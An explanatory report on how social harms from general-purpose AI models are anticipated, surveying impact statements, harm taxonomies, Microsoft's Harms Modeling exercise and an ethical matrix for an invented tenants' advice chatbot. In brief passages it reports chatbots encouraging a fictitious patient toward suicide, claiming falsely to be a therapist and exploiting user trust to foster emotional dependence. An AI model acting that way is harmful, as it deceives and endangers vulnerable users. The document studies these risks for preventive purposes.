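# Harms modelling for foundation models: how social harms are anticipated before deployment

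## What is harms modelling, and why are general-purpose models a hard case?

Harms modelling is the practice of working out, before an AI system is released, whom it could hurt, how, how badly and how likely that is. It developed around products with a known purpose. A bank's model for scoring loan applications, for example, has one use, so the people it can hurt are fairly easy to name: applicants it wrongly turns down, applicants who get a loan they can't repay, their families, and perhaps whole neighbourhoods where lending falls sharply. An analyst can start from those people and ask what might go wrong for each.

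Harms modelling is harder for a chat model because there is no single intended use to start from. The same model may tutor one person in algebra, translate a tenancy agreement for another, keep a lonely pensioner company and help a fraudster write scam messages. The company that built it chose none of these uses. A list of the people they affect would cover nearly everyone, including many who never use the model.

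Even the loan case has gone badly in practice. Lenders adopted automated mortgage approval understanding how it could increase profits but not how it could widen inequality in access to money, according to CCC's *Addressing Harms* (2024), an article by a task force of the Computing Community Consortium, an American body of computing researchers. The task force describes many such effects as "willfully unforeseen". Firms reward engineers for writing code, and the people who build a system rarely meet the people who will live with it. A known purpose makes harms foreseeable, but developers may still fail to foresee them. Some of the difficulty with general-purpose models comes from this same failure, and the rest comes from their lack of a known purpose.

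### Harm, risk and what a model does

A harm is damage to the interests, rights or wellbeing of a person, a group or society. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) defines it more briefly as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests". A risk is a harm that may occur, considered with its likelihood and severity. The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

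Social harms arise from people's use of a system and from its effects on groups and institutions. They include discrimination, deception, dependence and loss of work. A stakeholder is anyone the system can affect. Direct stakeholders, such as a loan officer or a loan applicant, use the system or are subject to its judgements. Indirect stakeholders, such as the applicant's children, are affected through someone else.

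Harm and risk both differ from model behaviour, which is what the model outputs. If a chat model writes a convincing fake invoice, that is behaviour, and nobody has lost anything yet. The harm comes when someone sends the invoice and a small firm pays it. The risk depends on how often that happens and how much the firms lose. The same invoice might also be used to teach bookkeepers to spot fraud.

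Laboratory tests mostly observe behaviour. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories, from violent crime to bad medical advice, and grades the responses on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. Each test consists of one prompt and one response, so the benchmark leaves out harms that build up over a long conversation or repeated use, as its designers acknowledge. A chatbot can therefore get a good grade and still cause considerable harm of this kind.

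Safety engineers use the word "hazard" for what lies between a system's behaviour and harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to do harm, and a risk as that hazard weighed by probability and severity. Its example is a language model whose biased completions favour some groups over others. The paper rates this risk as critical because incitement or discrimination could injure several people. That rating depends on both the completions and an assumption about who reads them and what those readers then do. For a general-purpose model, it depends mostly on the assumption.

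### Where the practice came from

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) place the practice of writing down a technology's consequences in the tradition of value-sensitive design and impact assessment. In value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, designers work out whose values a product affects while they can still change the product. The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders comes from this approach. Impact assessment is older. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to report the environmental effects of a major project before approving it, and from 1972 to 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to do something similar for new technologies.

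Harms modelling draws on threat modelling from computer security, in which engineers diagram a system, ask what an attacker could do at each point and rank the answers. Harms modelling follows similar steps but considers harm from any source, including well-meaning users and the system working exactly as designed. Microsoft later published an exercise of this kind for product teams. All these methods depend on having something definite to examine, such as the valley where a dam will be built or the diagram of a payment system.

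The demand that AI researchers do the same came late. In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer review should require authors to discuss both the good and bad consequences of their work. Two years later NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring a statement of broader impact with every submission. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) notes that the conference received more than 9,000 papers that year. The rule amounted to a large, unplanned experiment in whether the people who build AI can say what might go wrong with it.

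### What researchers wrote when a conference asked them

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that they averaged 169 words, or around seven sentences. About 10% of papers opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% among theory papers and 1% among papers on the social aspects of machine learning. "Positive" and its synonyms appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, compared with 3.6 for "negative", though Ashurst and colleagues call the count a crude proxy.

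Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed NeurIPS authors and found that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their broader impact statements, and just under half had spent less than one hour. Only 16% had asked anyone outside for help.

The conference told authors that they could declare a statement inapplicable if their work was "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". Read literally, this excused general-purpose models, which have the most uses of all. OpenAI's researchers still wrote a statement for their paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. It was the longest of the year, with 4,337 words on misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the team worked mainly on that analysis. The model's lack of a fixed purpose did not stop the researchers from thinking about harm when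 they were given time to do so.

Nanayakkara and colleagues coded 300 of the statements by hand for topic. Bias came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and labour in 6%. The statements were vague about timeframes. The most common topics were ones machine-learning researchers already studied, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of topics reflected foresight rather than habit.

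In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and asked researchers to concentrate on negative effects. Statements became less common, and Liu and colleagues found them in 32.9% of papers. They read 231 of these statements closely. Of these, 14% pointed to malicious users and 18% to uses outside the settings the researchers had in mind. Despite the new instruction, 36% discussed benefits. Only 11% proposed any way to reduce the harm, and 2.2% put one into effect. Liu and colleagues interpret this as researchers disclaiming control or responsibility, which seems fair for some papers. But a researcher who writes that a video method "can be utilized for a variety of purposes beyond our control" is also stating a fact about general methods.

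Similar rules had meanwhile spread to other conferences. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) describes versions at the machine-learning conferences ICML and ICLR, and at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, an ACL conference on language processing. They report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Where authors answered "no" to a question and had to explain why, 44.9% gave no explanation or one of ten words or fewer. A short reason can be a good one, but Jinnath and Zhao also found papers that claimed to discuss risks and cited a limitations section that dealt only with technical details.

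The current NeurIPS handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) requires no separate section but still expects authors to consider negative effects on society, and lists areas of concern such as surveillance, discrimination and deception.

These studies measure effort, topics and tone. None checks whether a harm that an author named in 2020 later happened, so they don't show how well researchers foresee harm when they try. They do show that most did not try very hard. Ashurst and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the conference, which required a statement but set no standard for it and rewarded nobody for a good one.

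### The unfinished object

Better incentives would not have removed the problem that the GPT-3 team faced. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report by more than a hundred people at Stanford University, described that problem in what became the usual way. It introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Most current writing uses "general-purpose model" as a synonym, but Bommasani and colleagues avoided that term because they wanted one that conveyed incompleteness, and they described foundation models as "unfinished intermediate objects".

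A foundation model is developed and used in five stages: people create data, someone curates it, a developer trains a model on it, someone adapts the model, and someone deploys the resulting system. The direct social effects come at the last stage, when people use the system. A model capable of producing toxic text may be tolerable inside an application that filters its output, and a well-behaved model can presumably do damage inside a carelessly designed product. Many of the choices that harm depends on are made by downstream developers, the people or companies that build applications on somebody else's model. They may work for a different organisation from the trainers and have a purpose the trainers never considered. So nobody can fully assess the model's harms without knowing how others will deploy it.

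Two further properties complicate harms modelling. First, some abilities appear without anyone having planned them, so an analyst's list of what a model can do may be wrong. GPT-3, for example, could take on a new task from a plain description in the prompt, which its makers had neither trained for nor expected. Second, when hundreds of applications are built on one model, they all inherit its flaws. Each flaw can therefore do more harm, but this is also the best reason to examine the model itself, because a repair there reaches every application.

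Product-safety law has the same difficulty. The AI Act defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies, such as in the instructions or sales material, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a departure from that purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour. The two definitions work well together for the loan scorer. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as given on the European Commission's page, includes no purpose, only "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. Without a particular purpose, it is hard to say what would count as a departure from it.

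Bommasani and colleagues' advice to developers was "Think ecosystem, act model". Most researchers control only the training stage, so at that stage they should measure the model on a representative set of stand-ins for later uses and publish the measurements, much as manufacturers publish data sheets for metals and plastics without knowing what a customer will build.

The analogy only partly holds. An engineer knows how the strength of steel affects the safety of a bridge, but nobody has an equivalent rule for estimating from a bias score how many people a hiring tool will wrongly reject. Bommasani and colleagues partly concede this when they warn against automatic metrics that ignore social and historical context. It is also difficult to draw a representative sample of future uses, because that requires knowing roughly what those uses will be.

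In 2021, a foundation model typically reached the public through someone else's adaptation of it. Now the large developers sell chat products directly, and Davies, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* that one company can both provide a model and deploy it. A consumer chat product is finished in a way that a bare model is not, but its purpose is still open, because users decide what it is for each time they type. A developer that also deploys its model therefore gains control over filters and warnings but still has no fixed purpose to analyse.

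Davies and colleagues use the chain to divide the work of anticipating harms. The model's developer is the one who can study what the model has learned from its training data. One of their examples is Wikipedia, a common source of such data, where only 19% of biographies are about women. The downstream developer is best placed to foresee harms in a particular setting, such as a photo-editing app whose "beauty" filter makes users look thinner or lighter-skinned. They argue that if the model's developer does nothing, each downstream developer has to decide alone how much care to pay for, and the most careful ones bear costs that their competitors avoid. This race to the bottom is a prediction made in a position paper, though a believable one.

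### A list, a pathway and an estimate

People who speak of modelling harms can mean three different products, and a general-purpose model makes each of them difficult in its own way.

The most modest form of harms modelling is a list of harms. An ordered list with definitions is a harm taxonomy, which gives developers, regulators and people who report failures a common vocabulary. A list can be useful even if it is incomplete, and there are reasons to doubt that any list for a general-purpose model could be complete. But a list alone does not show a developer where to intervene. Fraud, for example, might call for a change to the training data, a filter, an identity check on customers or a discussion with banks.

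To anticipate harms, the developer needs an account of how each one comes about: who does what with the model, what it outputs, who acts on the output and who is harmed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published safety policies, checks whether they set out these step-by-step causal pathways. One company had written that it would determine whether a system could cause harm "in special use cases". It scored 10% on this criterion because it mentioned uses without tracing what could follow from them. Pathways depend on the specifics of use, and *ECHO* (2025) holds that anyone anticipating harm has to consider both the field of application and the stakeholder's role. A general-purpose model specifies neither, so the analyst has to supply them by imagining cases.

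The most ambitious product is an estimate of likelihood and severity. A simple formula shows what it would take:

expected harm = the sum, over all uses, of (number of times people use the model that way) × (chance of the bad behaviour in that use) × (chance that the behaviour leads to harm) × (severity of the harm)

The sum has one term for the loan scorer, and the bank knows much of it. If 50,000 creditworthy people apply in a year and the model wrongly refuses 2% of them, 1,000 people lose a loan they should have had. (The numbers here and below are invented.) Now suppose tests show that a chat model gives dangerous advice in answer to one in every thousand questions about medicines. If people ask it 100,000 of these questions a year, it gives 100 dangerous answers; if they ask 100 million, it gives 100,000. How many of those answers injure someone depends on how many people follow the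 advice without asking a pharmacist, which the tests did not measure. Advice about medicines is also just one of the model's thousands of uses. A developer with an earlier model on the market can use that model's usage figures to estimate the first factor, but this helps with the uses people have already found and hardly at all with those that only the new model makes possible.

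## Which harms do the published lists name?

Most lists of harms start with someone collecting every mention of harm they can find, grouping similar ones, then naming and defining each group. What gets onto the list depends heavily on where they look. Some people search published research, some hold workshops with experts, and some read reports of things that have already gone wrong.

Grouping the harms also takes considerable judgement. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) drew the categories in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* from 172 papers and frameworks about algorithms of every kind. They found these by searching a large database of computing research for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", following up citations and adding reports they already knew of. Two researchers created a new code for each new kind of harm they found and merged codes that meant the same thing,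 such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". If one term was cited often enough to dominate a cluster of related codes, it became the name of the category. They stopped adding papers when new ones no longer produced new themes.

Shelby and colleagues sort harms into five themes, which they divide into twenty categories. Representational harms are demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of a group. Allocative harms are unfair shares of things like jobs and loans, and quality-of-service harms arise when a product works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms include harassment and stalking, and societal harms include damage to the information that everyone relies on. Shelby and colleagues kept the names "representational", "allocative" and "quality-of-service" because research on fair machine learning already used them. A harm that computing researchers have discussed for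 years is therefore likely to get its own theme, while one they have barely noticed has to fit under another.

### The founding list for language models

Later lists for language models often cite *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind. The team began work in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The report lists 21 risks in six areas and labels each as already observed or only anticipated.

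| Area | An example | Observed | Anticipated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | A model finishes a sentence about two Muslims with a shooting | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards | A model gives out a named woman's home address | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation harms | A model puts a sudden headache and double vision down to a hangover, when the user needs an ambulance | 3 | 0 |
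| Malicious uses | A fraudster has a model write as a family member to get someone's bank details | 0 | 4 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | A chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist | 1 | 2 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Cheap imitations of an author's style eat into the author's sales | 2 | 2 |

Researchers had obtained the ending in the top row from GPT-3. Weidinger and colleagues invented the exchanges in the next four rows as illustrations. They wrote no exchange for the last area because effects on jobs or the climate don't show up well in a conversation.

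The 2021 report drew its risks from research on ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, from civil society reports and the news, and from its writers' own experience. A shorter version, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, gives more detail on how the risks were gathered. Researchers at DeepMind, which builds such models, held workshops to identify possible risks, then reviewed the literature to check for gaps. Working for a developer helps people see how a model might fail, but probably helps them less in seeing what the failure is like for a benefits claimant. The 2021 report mentions work with outside partners and communities as future work.

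The team also deliberately excluded harms from training, such as the treatment of people who label data, along with models that handle images as well as text and anything that would require abilities several years away. Models that take in pictures and speech are now common, so the restriction to text suits current models poorly. Risks that depend on a specific application were excluded too, and the 2022 version gives psychotherapy chatbots as an example. For a general-purpose model this is the most serious exclusion, because so much of the social harm arises in applications. But the team could hardly have covered every application, and they made an exception for chatbots that hold general conversations.

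### What "observed" meant

In the 2021 report, an "observed" risk is a well-documented problem that developers should already be measuring and reducing, while an "anticipated" risk needs more analysis to establish how likely it is and when it matters. The 21 risks split 11 to 10 between these labels, largely by area. Every risk of discrimination and misinformation was labelled observed, and every malicious use was labelled anticipated. This pattern may reflect access as much as danger. In 2021 only a few research groups and application developers could use the largest models, so few criminals had had the chance to misuse them.

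Weidinger and colleagues also class some risks as "observed" when researchers have observed only the model's behaviour and are still anticipating the harm. One is the risk that a model leads users to act unethically or illegally. As evidence, they cite tests in which GPT-3 did little better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of actions. No user in those tests did anything wrong. For material harm from bad medical advice, they cite medical practitioners who tried out a chatbot built on GPT-3 and found that it encouraged a fictitious patient to commit suicide. A sensible developer would act on such alarming behaviour, even though no real patient was involved.

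Two risks changed labels between the 2021 and 2022 versions. Cheap disinformation went from anticipated to observed, although the later version's evidence includes a student's convincing GPT-3 blog post and a study of machine-written fake news, both of which the earlier version had already cited. Unequal access to the benefits of language models went from observed to anticipated. The 2022 version reserves "observed" for risks with evidence from language models themselves, which would explain this second change, since the earlier evidence on access was mostly about technology in general. Both changes are defensible, but they matter to anyone who uses the labels as a rough guide to likelihood, because they happened within about a year and the first rested largely on old evidence.

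### Later lists and where their makers looked

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) began with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. Participants produced a set of categories in one workshop and discussed in another whether the categories could be measured. Researchers then spent a year reviewing the literature on each category. The framework addresses the problem of the unfinished model by separating what people can evaluate in a base system, with no application in mind, from what they can evaluate only in society.

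Solaiman and colleagues list seven categories for the base system: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. The five categories for society are trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. The list includes the workers whom the DeepMind team set aside. It mostly leaves out harms that nobody has documented, because it is restricted to impacts that have already occurred or that follow directly from current and emerging methods.

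Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) wrote *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* partly because they thought governments were paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms already under way. They analysed 167 papers and sorted what they found into 14 categories, at the level of the individual, society and the biosphere. Many of the papers were about bias and discrimination. Overdependence on AI came up less often, although the researchers warn that this doesn't make it unimportant.

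They are right to be cautious, because a count of papers measures what researchers choose to study. Bias was also the most common of the familiar topics in the NeurIPS impact statements. The database search behind the map also excluded commentaries and "grey literature", meaning reports issued outside academic publishing. Charities and consumer groups publish much of their work that way, so the search may have missed harms that they noticed first.

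*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) started from incidents in AIAAIC, a public database that then held more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI and other automated systems. The group, volunteers around AIAAIC, also drew on human rights charters and earlier lists. They wanted a list that journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens could use. In nine rounds of testing between February and April 2024, members made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, compared their answers, and rewrote definitions where people had classified the same event differently.

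The list has nine types of harm, from loss of autonomy to environmental damage, and 69 specific harms within them. It was a strength that the testing checked whether different people classified the same event the same way. But the only participants were members of the working group, who had helped write the definitions.

Lists built from incidents also miss some harms, because someone has to notice a harm and write about it before it can enter a database. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to publicise their own failures. A slow harm with no obvious date is presumably harder to report than a wrongful arrest.

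The more recent *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) orders harms by when they arise. Its five groups are harms before deployment, such as privacy violations in the training data; harmful outputs; deliberate misuse; effects on society; and harms in particular applications. Chen and colleagues screened 1,986 records, kept 200 studies and interviewed ten experts. They found the studies by searching for set phrases within clusters of harm they had chosen beforehand, such as "ghost work" for the labour cluster. This made the search orderly, but a harm without a search phrase was unlikely to be included.

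In August 2024, Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released the AI Risk Repository, a collection of 777 risks that they had extracted from 43 earlier frameworks. They have added more since. They classify each risk by cause and by subject. The causal classification records whether a person or an AI system brings the harm about, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The subject classification has seven domains and 23 subdomains. The repository's total overstates the number of different harms because it counts the same risk again each time another framework mentions it.

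Agreement between these lists is weak evidence that they include the right harms, because the lists are not independent. Chen and colleagues state that the DeepMind taxonomy informed theirs, Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed both the DeepMind list and the one by Shelby and colleagues before drafting, and the MIT team adapted its subject classification from the 2022 DeepMind paper. Lists whose makers started from different material agree less. Abercrombie and colleagues compared nine lists, including their own and one that covers only speech generators. Eight covered psychological harm, but only four covered damage to reputation and four covered damage to the environment.

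### Where does emotional dependence go?

Suppose a widower talks every evening to a chatbot that is always friendly. After some months, he has stopped phoning his friends and panics when the service is down. This is a plausible case, and these lists should cover the kind of harm it describes.

Emotional dependence is not one of the 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues list, though a careful reader could infer it by combining several passages. Under the risk of treating chatbots as human, their example is a user who wants therapy "or a friend". The harms they draw from it are bad therapy, misplaced trust and disappointment when the chatbot falls short, whereas the widower's trouble arises because the chatbot does meet his needs. Under the risk of exploiting users' trust, they mention addictive applications, but as something that others might create with the private information that users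 give away. They also note that video recommendation can lead to excessive use, and that chatbots might follow the same pattern.

Dependence on a product probably fits best under "interpersonal harms" among Shelby and colleagues' themes, although the typical cases there involve one person hurting another. It fits none of Solaiman and colleagues' seven categories for base systems, which makes sense, since dependence develops between a person and a product over time. It would have to go under trustworthiness and autonomy, among their categories for society. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues name overdependence in people's dealings with computers. Dependence is not among the fifteen headings in Chen and colleagues' taxonomy, and their group for particular applications covers high-stakes decisions, education, and professional and creative work, but not companionship. The MIT repository puts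 it under human-computer interaction, in a subdomain called "overreliance and unsafe use".

Only Abercrombie and colleagues give it a clear entry of its own, listing "addiction" under psychological harm and defining it as emotional or material dependence on technology. But the widower also fits "alienation/isolation", and "anxiety/depression" if his mood suffers, so two annotators could agree on every fact about him and still classify his case differently. The definitions also overlap, since addiction may cause anxiety and depression and may result from either manipulation or over-reliance.

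Abercrombie and colleagues did not intend their specific harms to be mutually exclusive, and annotators may choose as many as apply. That seems right for describing one man's situation, because several bad things have happened to him, but it causes trouble when counting cases. If one team files cases involving both addiction and isolation under addiction, and another files them under isolation, each will find that the other's main problem is rare. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge overlap between their technical and societal categories, but this does little damage so far as the categories serve to organise a review.

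The widower's case also spans several levels, with a cause (the chatbot's human-like manner), a behaviour (a warm reply) and a harm (the lost friendships). The DeepMind areas mix these levels. "Misinformation" describes a kind of output, "malicious uses" somebody's intention, and "human-computer interaction" a setting. So a false claim about a medicine belongs to one area if the model got it wrong and to another if a user asked for a convincing lie to spread, even though the harm to a patient who believes it is the same.

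The categories are even more mixed when several lists are combined. The Allen Institute for AI's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, an undated catalogue, includes kinds of content that a filter should catch (sexual, hateful, violent), dangerous abilities that a model might have (persuasion, long-term planning), points at which engineering can fail, and harms to people and organisations. Its descriptions use the word "dependence" once, in an entry on catastrophic risks, to mean a whole society's dependence on AI. The lists of harmful content would not help the widower anyway, because a chatbot might exploit trust with replies that no filter would or should stop. In an example invented by Weidinger and colleagues, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the user's mood and asks how the user is feeling today.

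Sorting harms by cause is still useful, because the same harm can need different fixes. A model can reveal a private fact because it memorised the training data, or because it guessed correctly from other things the person wrote. The victim suffers the same harm either way, but cleaning the data helps only with memorised facts. Weidinger and colleagues, who were writing largely for people who build models, separate the two for this reason. Abercrombie and colleagues were writing for people harmed by models and deliberately left causes out, although one remains in their definition of over-reliance, which starts with a state of mind and then lists its effects. The MIT team's double classification is a sensible solution because it lets readers look up either the cause or the subject.

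None of the headings on these lists would help the widower's developer estimate how many users are like him. The closest are labels for whether a harm has been observed or only anticipated, or, in Abercrombie and colleagues' scheme, whether a harm in a given incident was actual or potential. Neither label distinguishes a harm that has happened twice from one that happens every day. Chen and colleagues set out to code their studies for severity and prevalence, which is an improvement, but findings from different models and different users are hard to combine into a rate. They also cite ChatGPT's growth from 100 million weekly users in late 2023 to 700 million by August 2025. If the share of users who become dependent had stayed constant, their number would have grown sevenfold without changing the entry on the list.

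A developer also cannot work out how much harm a model will do from how often it misbehaves. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model which is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one which is right half the time, because people will rely on the more accurate model and be less ready for its mistakes. They offer no data for this, but it is surely possible, so a model that makes fewer errors could do more harm.

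### What a list is good for

Defenders of these lists can reply that most of this criticism expects too much of them. Shelby and colleagues call theirs a starting place for reflection, intended for practitioners who know very little about harm. Some overlap doesn't hurt those readers and may even help them, since listing emotional dependence under three headings gives them three chances to notice it. Weidinger and colleagues also describe their taxonomy as a starting point that others will need to update. An advisory body to the United Nations called the attempt to list all AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". Abercrombie and colleagues quote the remark but continue because they think an unfinished list is still worth having.

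Listing many harms together can also keep a developer from reducing one harm in a way that worsens another. The DeepMind report gives the example of tools that detect toxic language, which wrongly flag the speech of marginalised groups more often than other people's. A team that worked only on toxicity could therefore silence some of the people it meant to protect. If discrimination is on the same list, the team has a reason to check for this.

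A taxonomy meant to prompt thought also directs it, and Shelby and colleagues concede that a taxonomy can draw action to some issues over others. A product team that works through DeepMind's 21 risks one by one may feel that it has been thorough and still miss a harm that isn't listed. Only an experiment can show whether people with a list foresee more harms than people without one, or just different ones.

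The other argument for lists is that they give everyone a shared vocabulary. Abercrombie and colleagues point to aerospace and healthcare, where engineers have long relied on common terms for what can go wrong, and Shelby and colleagues complain that different groups use different words for similar harms. So far, the field has responded with more vocabularies. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, the two main places where the public can report an incident, define harms differently and produce inconsistent results. In the case of the widower, one list has "addiction", another "overdependence" and a third "overreliance", though many writers use "overreliance" to mean believing a wrong answer, which has nothing to do with loneliness. A common list would help a great deal, and agreeing on one matters more than which one is chosen.

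Even if the published lists named the same harms, assessors would still have to judge how much each one matters in a particular deployment. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), which proposes a way to assess one deployment at a time, calls harm taxonomies "invaluable for mapping the harm landscape" but too broad for individual risk assessments. Its example is false information, which may be a high risk when people ask a model about politics and a low one when they ask it for a short story. Similarly, emotional dependence should be a high priority for a company that sells a chatbot as a companion, but it can probably be a low one for a company that uses the same model to help people fill in tax forms.

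## How are the harms of one application worked out?

Microsoft designed its Harms Modeling exercise for a team assessing one product. In its undated guide for product teams, *Foundations of assessing harm*, the team first defines the product's purpose, uses and stakeholders, and then asks how the product could hurt somebody. One person can do this alone, but Microsoft prefers a mixed group of developers, designers, user researchers and managers.

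In an invented example, a housing charity wants to give private tenants free advice through a chatbot on its website. It pays an AI company for access to a general-purpose model and hires a small software firm, which adds instructions for the model, the text of the charity's leaflets and a chat window. The AI company is the model's maker, and the charity and the software firm together are the chatbot's builder.

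### Purpose, uses and people

The chatbot is meant to help tenants understand and use their rights. That purpose is too vague to analyse, so the team lists its planned uses: explaining a landlord's letter, drafting a letter that asks for repairs, and telling people where to find a lawyer.

Next come the stakeholders. Microsoft asks the same questions about customers and about everybody else: what do they value, how should they benefit, and how could the technology harm them? It sorts them into four types:

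- Project sponsors, here the charity's trustees and the city council that funds the chatbot.
- Technology builders, here the software firm's developers and the staff who write the leaflets.
- Direct and indirect stakeholders. Tenants use the chatbot directly. It also affects their children, their landlords, the housing court and the advisers who answer the charity's phone line.
- Marginalised populations, such as tenants who read little English, disabled tenants and tenants who live with a violent partner.

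The types overlap, since a disabled tenant is also a direct stakeholder. The overlap doesn't matter, because the list only has to stop the team from forgetting people, and the last type makes the team ask who might fare much worse than the average user. *ECHO* instead divides stakeholders into active ones, who build, run or use a system, and passive ones, who are affected by it without doing any of these. Landlords and tenants' children are passive stakeholders of the chatbot, so a survey of its users would miss them.

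### Four ways to write down a harm

Microsoft suggests four sentence patterns for describing harms. They cover intended use, unintended use, system errors and malicious misuse. Each includes a feature, a stakeholder and a harm.

| Pattern | Harm statement for the tenants' chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use | If a tenant uses the letter-drafting feature to demand repairs, the tenant could lose the home, because the landlord retaliates by refusing to renew the lease. |
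| Unintended use | If a tenant tries to use the chatbot to plan how to leave a violent partner, the tenant could suffer more violence when the partner finds the saved chat. |
| System error | If the letter-explaining feature gives the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction notice, the tenant could miss the real deadline and lose the home. |
| Misuse | A dishonest landlord could use the letter-drafting feature to frighten tenants into leaving homes they have a right to stay in. |

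The pattern for intended use is probably the most valuable, because ordinary testing is meant to find mistakes and the first statement describes a harm that involves none. The letter is accurate and polite, and the tenant asked for it, but the tenant still ends up without a home. A developer who thinks of harm as malfunction would not write that statement unless the pattern prompted them to.

To help teams fill in the last part of each statement, Microsoft's *Types of harm* lists ten types under five headings: injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, environmental impact, and erosion of social and democratic structures. Each type comes with more specific harms, questions and an example. Under "loss of effective remedy", one question is how people could contest a decision that the technology makes. This matters because a tenant who loses a home after bad advice from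 a chatbot, for example, may have nobody to complain to.

Other prompts have to be adapted to the application. Microsoft's example of housing discrimination is a queuing algorithm that makes people with international-sounding names wait longer for housing vouchers. The tenants' chatbot doesn't allocate housing, but if its advice is worse in Somali than in English, more Somali speakers will lose their homes, which is a similar result. A hurried team might miss this and write "not applicable".

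### A table from food ethics

A team can write many harm statements and find that most of them are about the same people. The ethical matrix gives each group a row, so a neglected group shows up as a row of empty cells.

The bioethicist Ben Mepham introduced the ethical matrix in 1994 to help people judge new technologies in food and farming (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006, *Ethical Matrix Manual*). The columns come from four principles of medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly (Mepham, 2000, *The role of food ethics in food policy*). Mepham merged the first two into "well-being", which left three columns. The rows were producers, consumers, treated animals, and wild plants and animals.

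Mepham tried the matrix on bovine somatotrophin, a genetically engineered hormone that farmers inject into cows. Schroeder and Palmer (2003), in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, use the same case to test the method. The hormone raises milk yield by up to 15%, but also raises the risk of mastitis, a painful inflammation of the udder, by at least 15–45%. They cite a European Commission report which found that animal welfare did not appear to have been an issue when the United States decided on the hormone. Anyone filling in a matrix with a row for cows would at least have had to consider it.

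Schroeder and Palmer conclude that the matrix helps people find the relevant facts but not weigh them. Some users score each cell from −2 to +2. Mepham and colleagues call adding up these scores "a serious misuse", because the scores are rough and the cells do not matter equally. Schroeder and Palmer would leave the weighing to discussion among stakeholders, followed by a vote if necessary.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who founded the audit firm ORCAA, and Hanna Gunn adapted the matrix for AI in a book chapter published in 2020. They kept the rows but replaced the fixed principles in the columns with the stakeholders' own concerns. In *Algorithmic Stakeholders*, O'Neil recommends asking representatives of each group what success and failure would mean to them, and giving a subgroup its own row if its concerns differ. In a matrix for a hiring system, older candidates would have one row and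 disabled candidates another. She admits the results are subjective and presents the matrix as a way to make sure nobody has missed an obvious problem.

Matrices for AI now often list problematic system behaviours as columns, according to *ECHO*. This suits developers, who can change a behaviour more easily than a concern. The matrix below follows that layout.

| Stakeholder | States the law wrongly | Drafts a forceful letter | Keeps a record of chats |
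| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenants facing eviction | Miss a deadline and lose the home | Provoke the landlord into ending the tenancy | Have to explain in court what they told the chatbot about unpaid rent |
| Tenants who read little English | Lose the home too, with less chance of spotting the mistake | Sign accusations they cannot read | Avoid asking for help, for fear that immigration officials will see the chat |
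| Tenants with a violent partner | Stay because they wrongly believe they cannot end a joint tenancy | Give away their plans when the landlord's reply arrives | Suffer an attack after the partner reads the chat |
| The charity's advisers | Meet clients only after the deadline, when they can do little | Deal with angry landlords about letters they never saw | Lose clients' trust if the chats leak |
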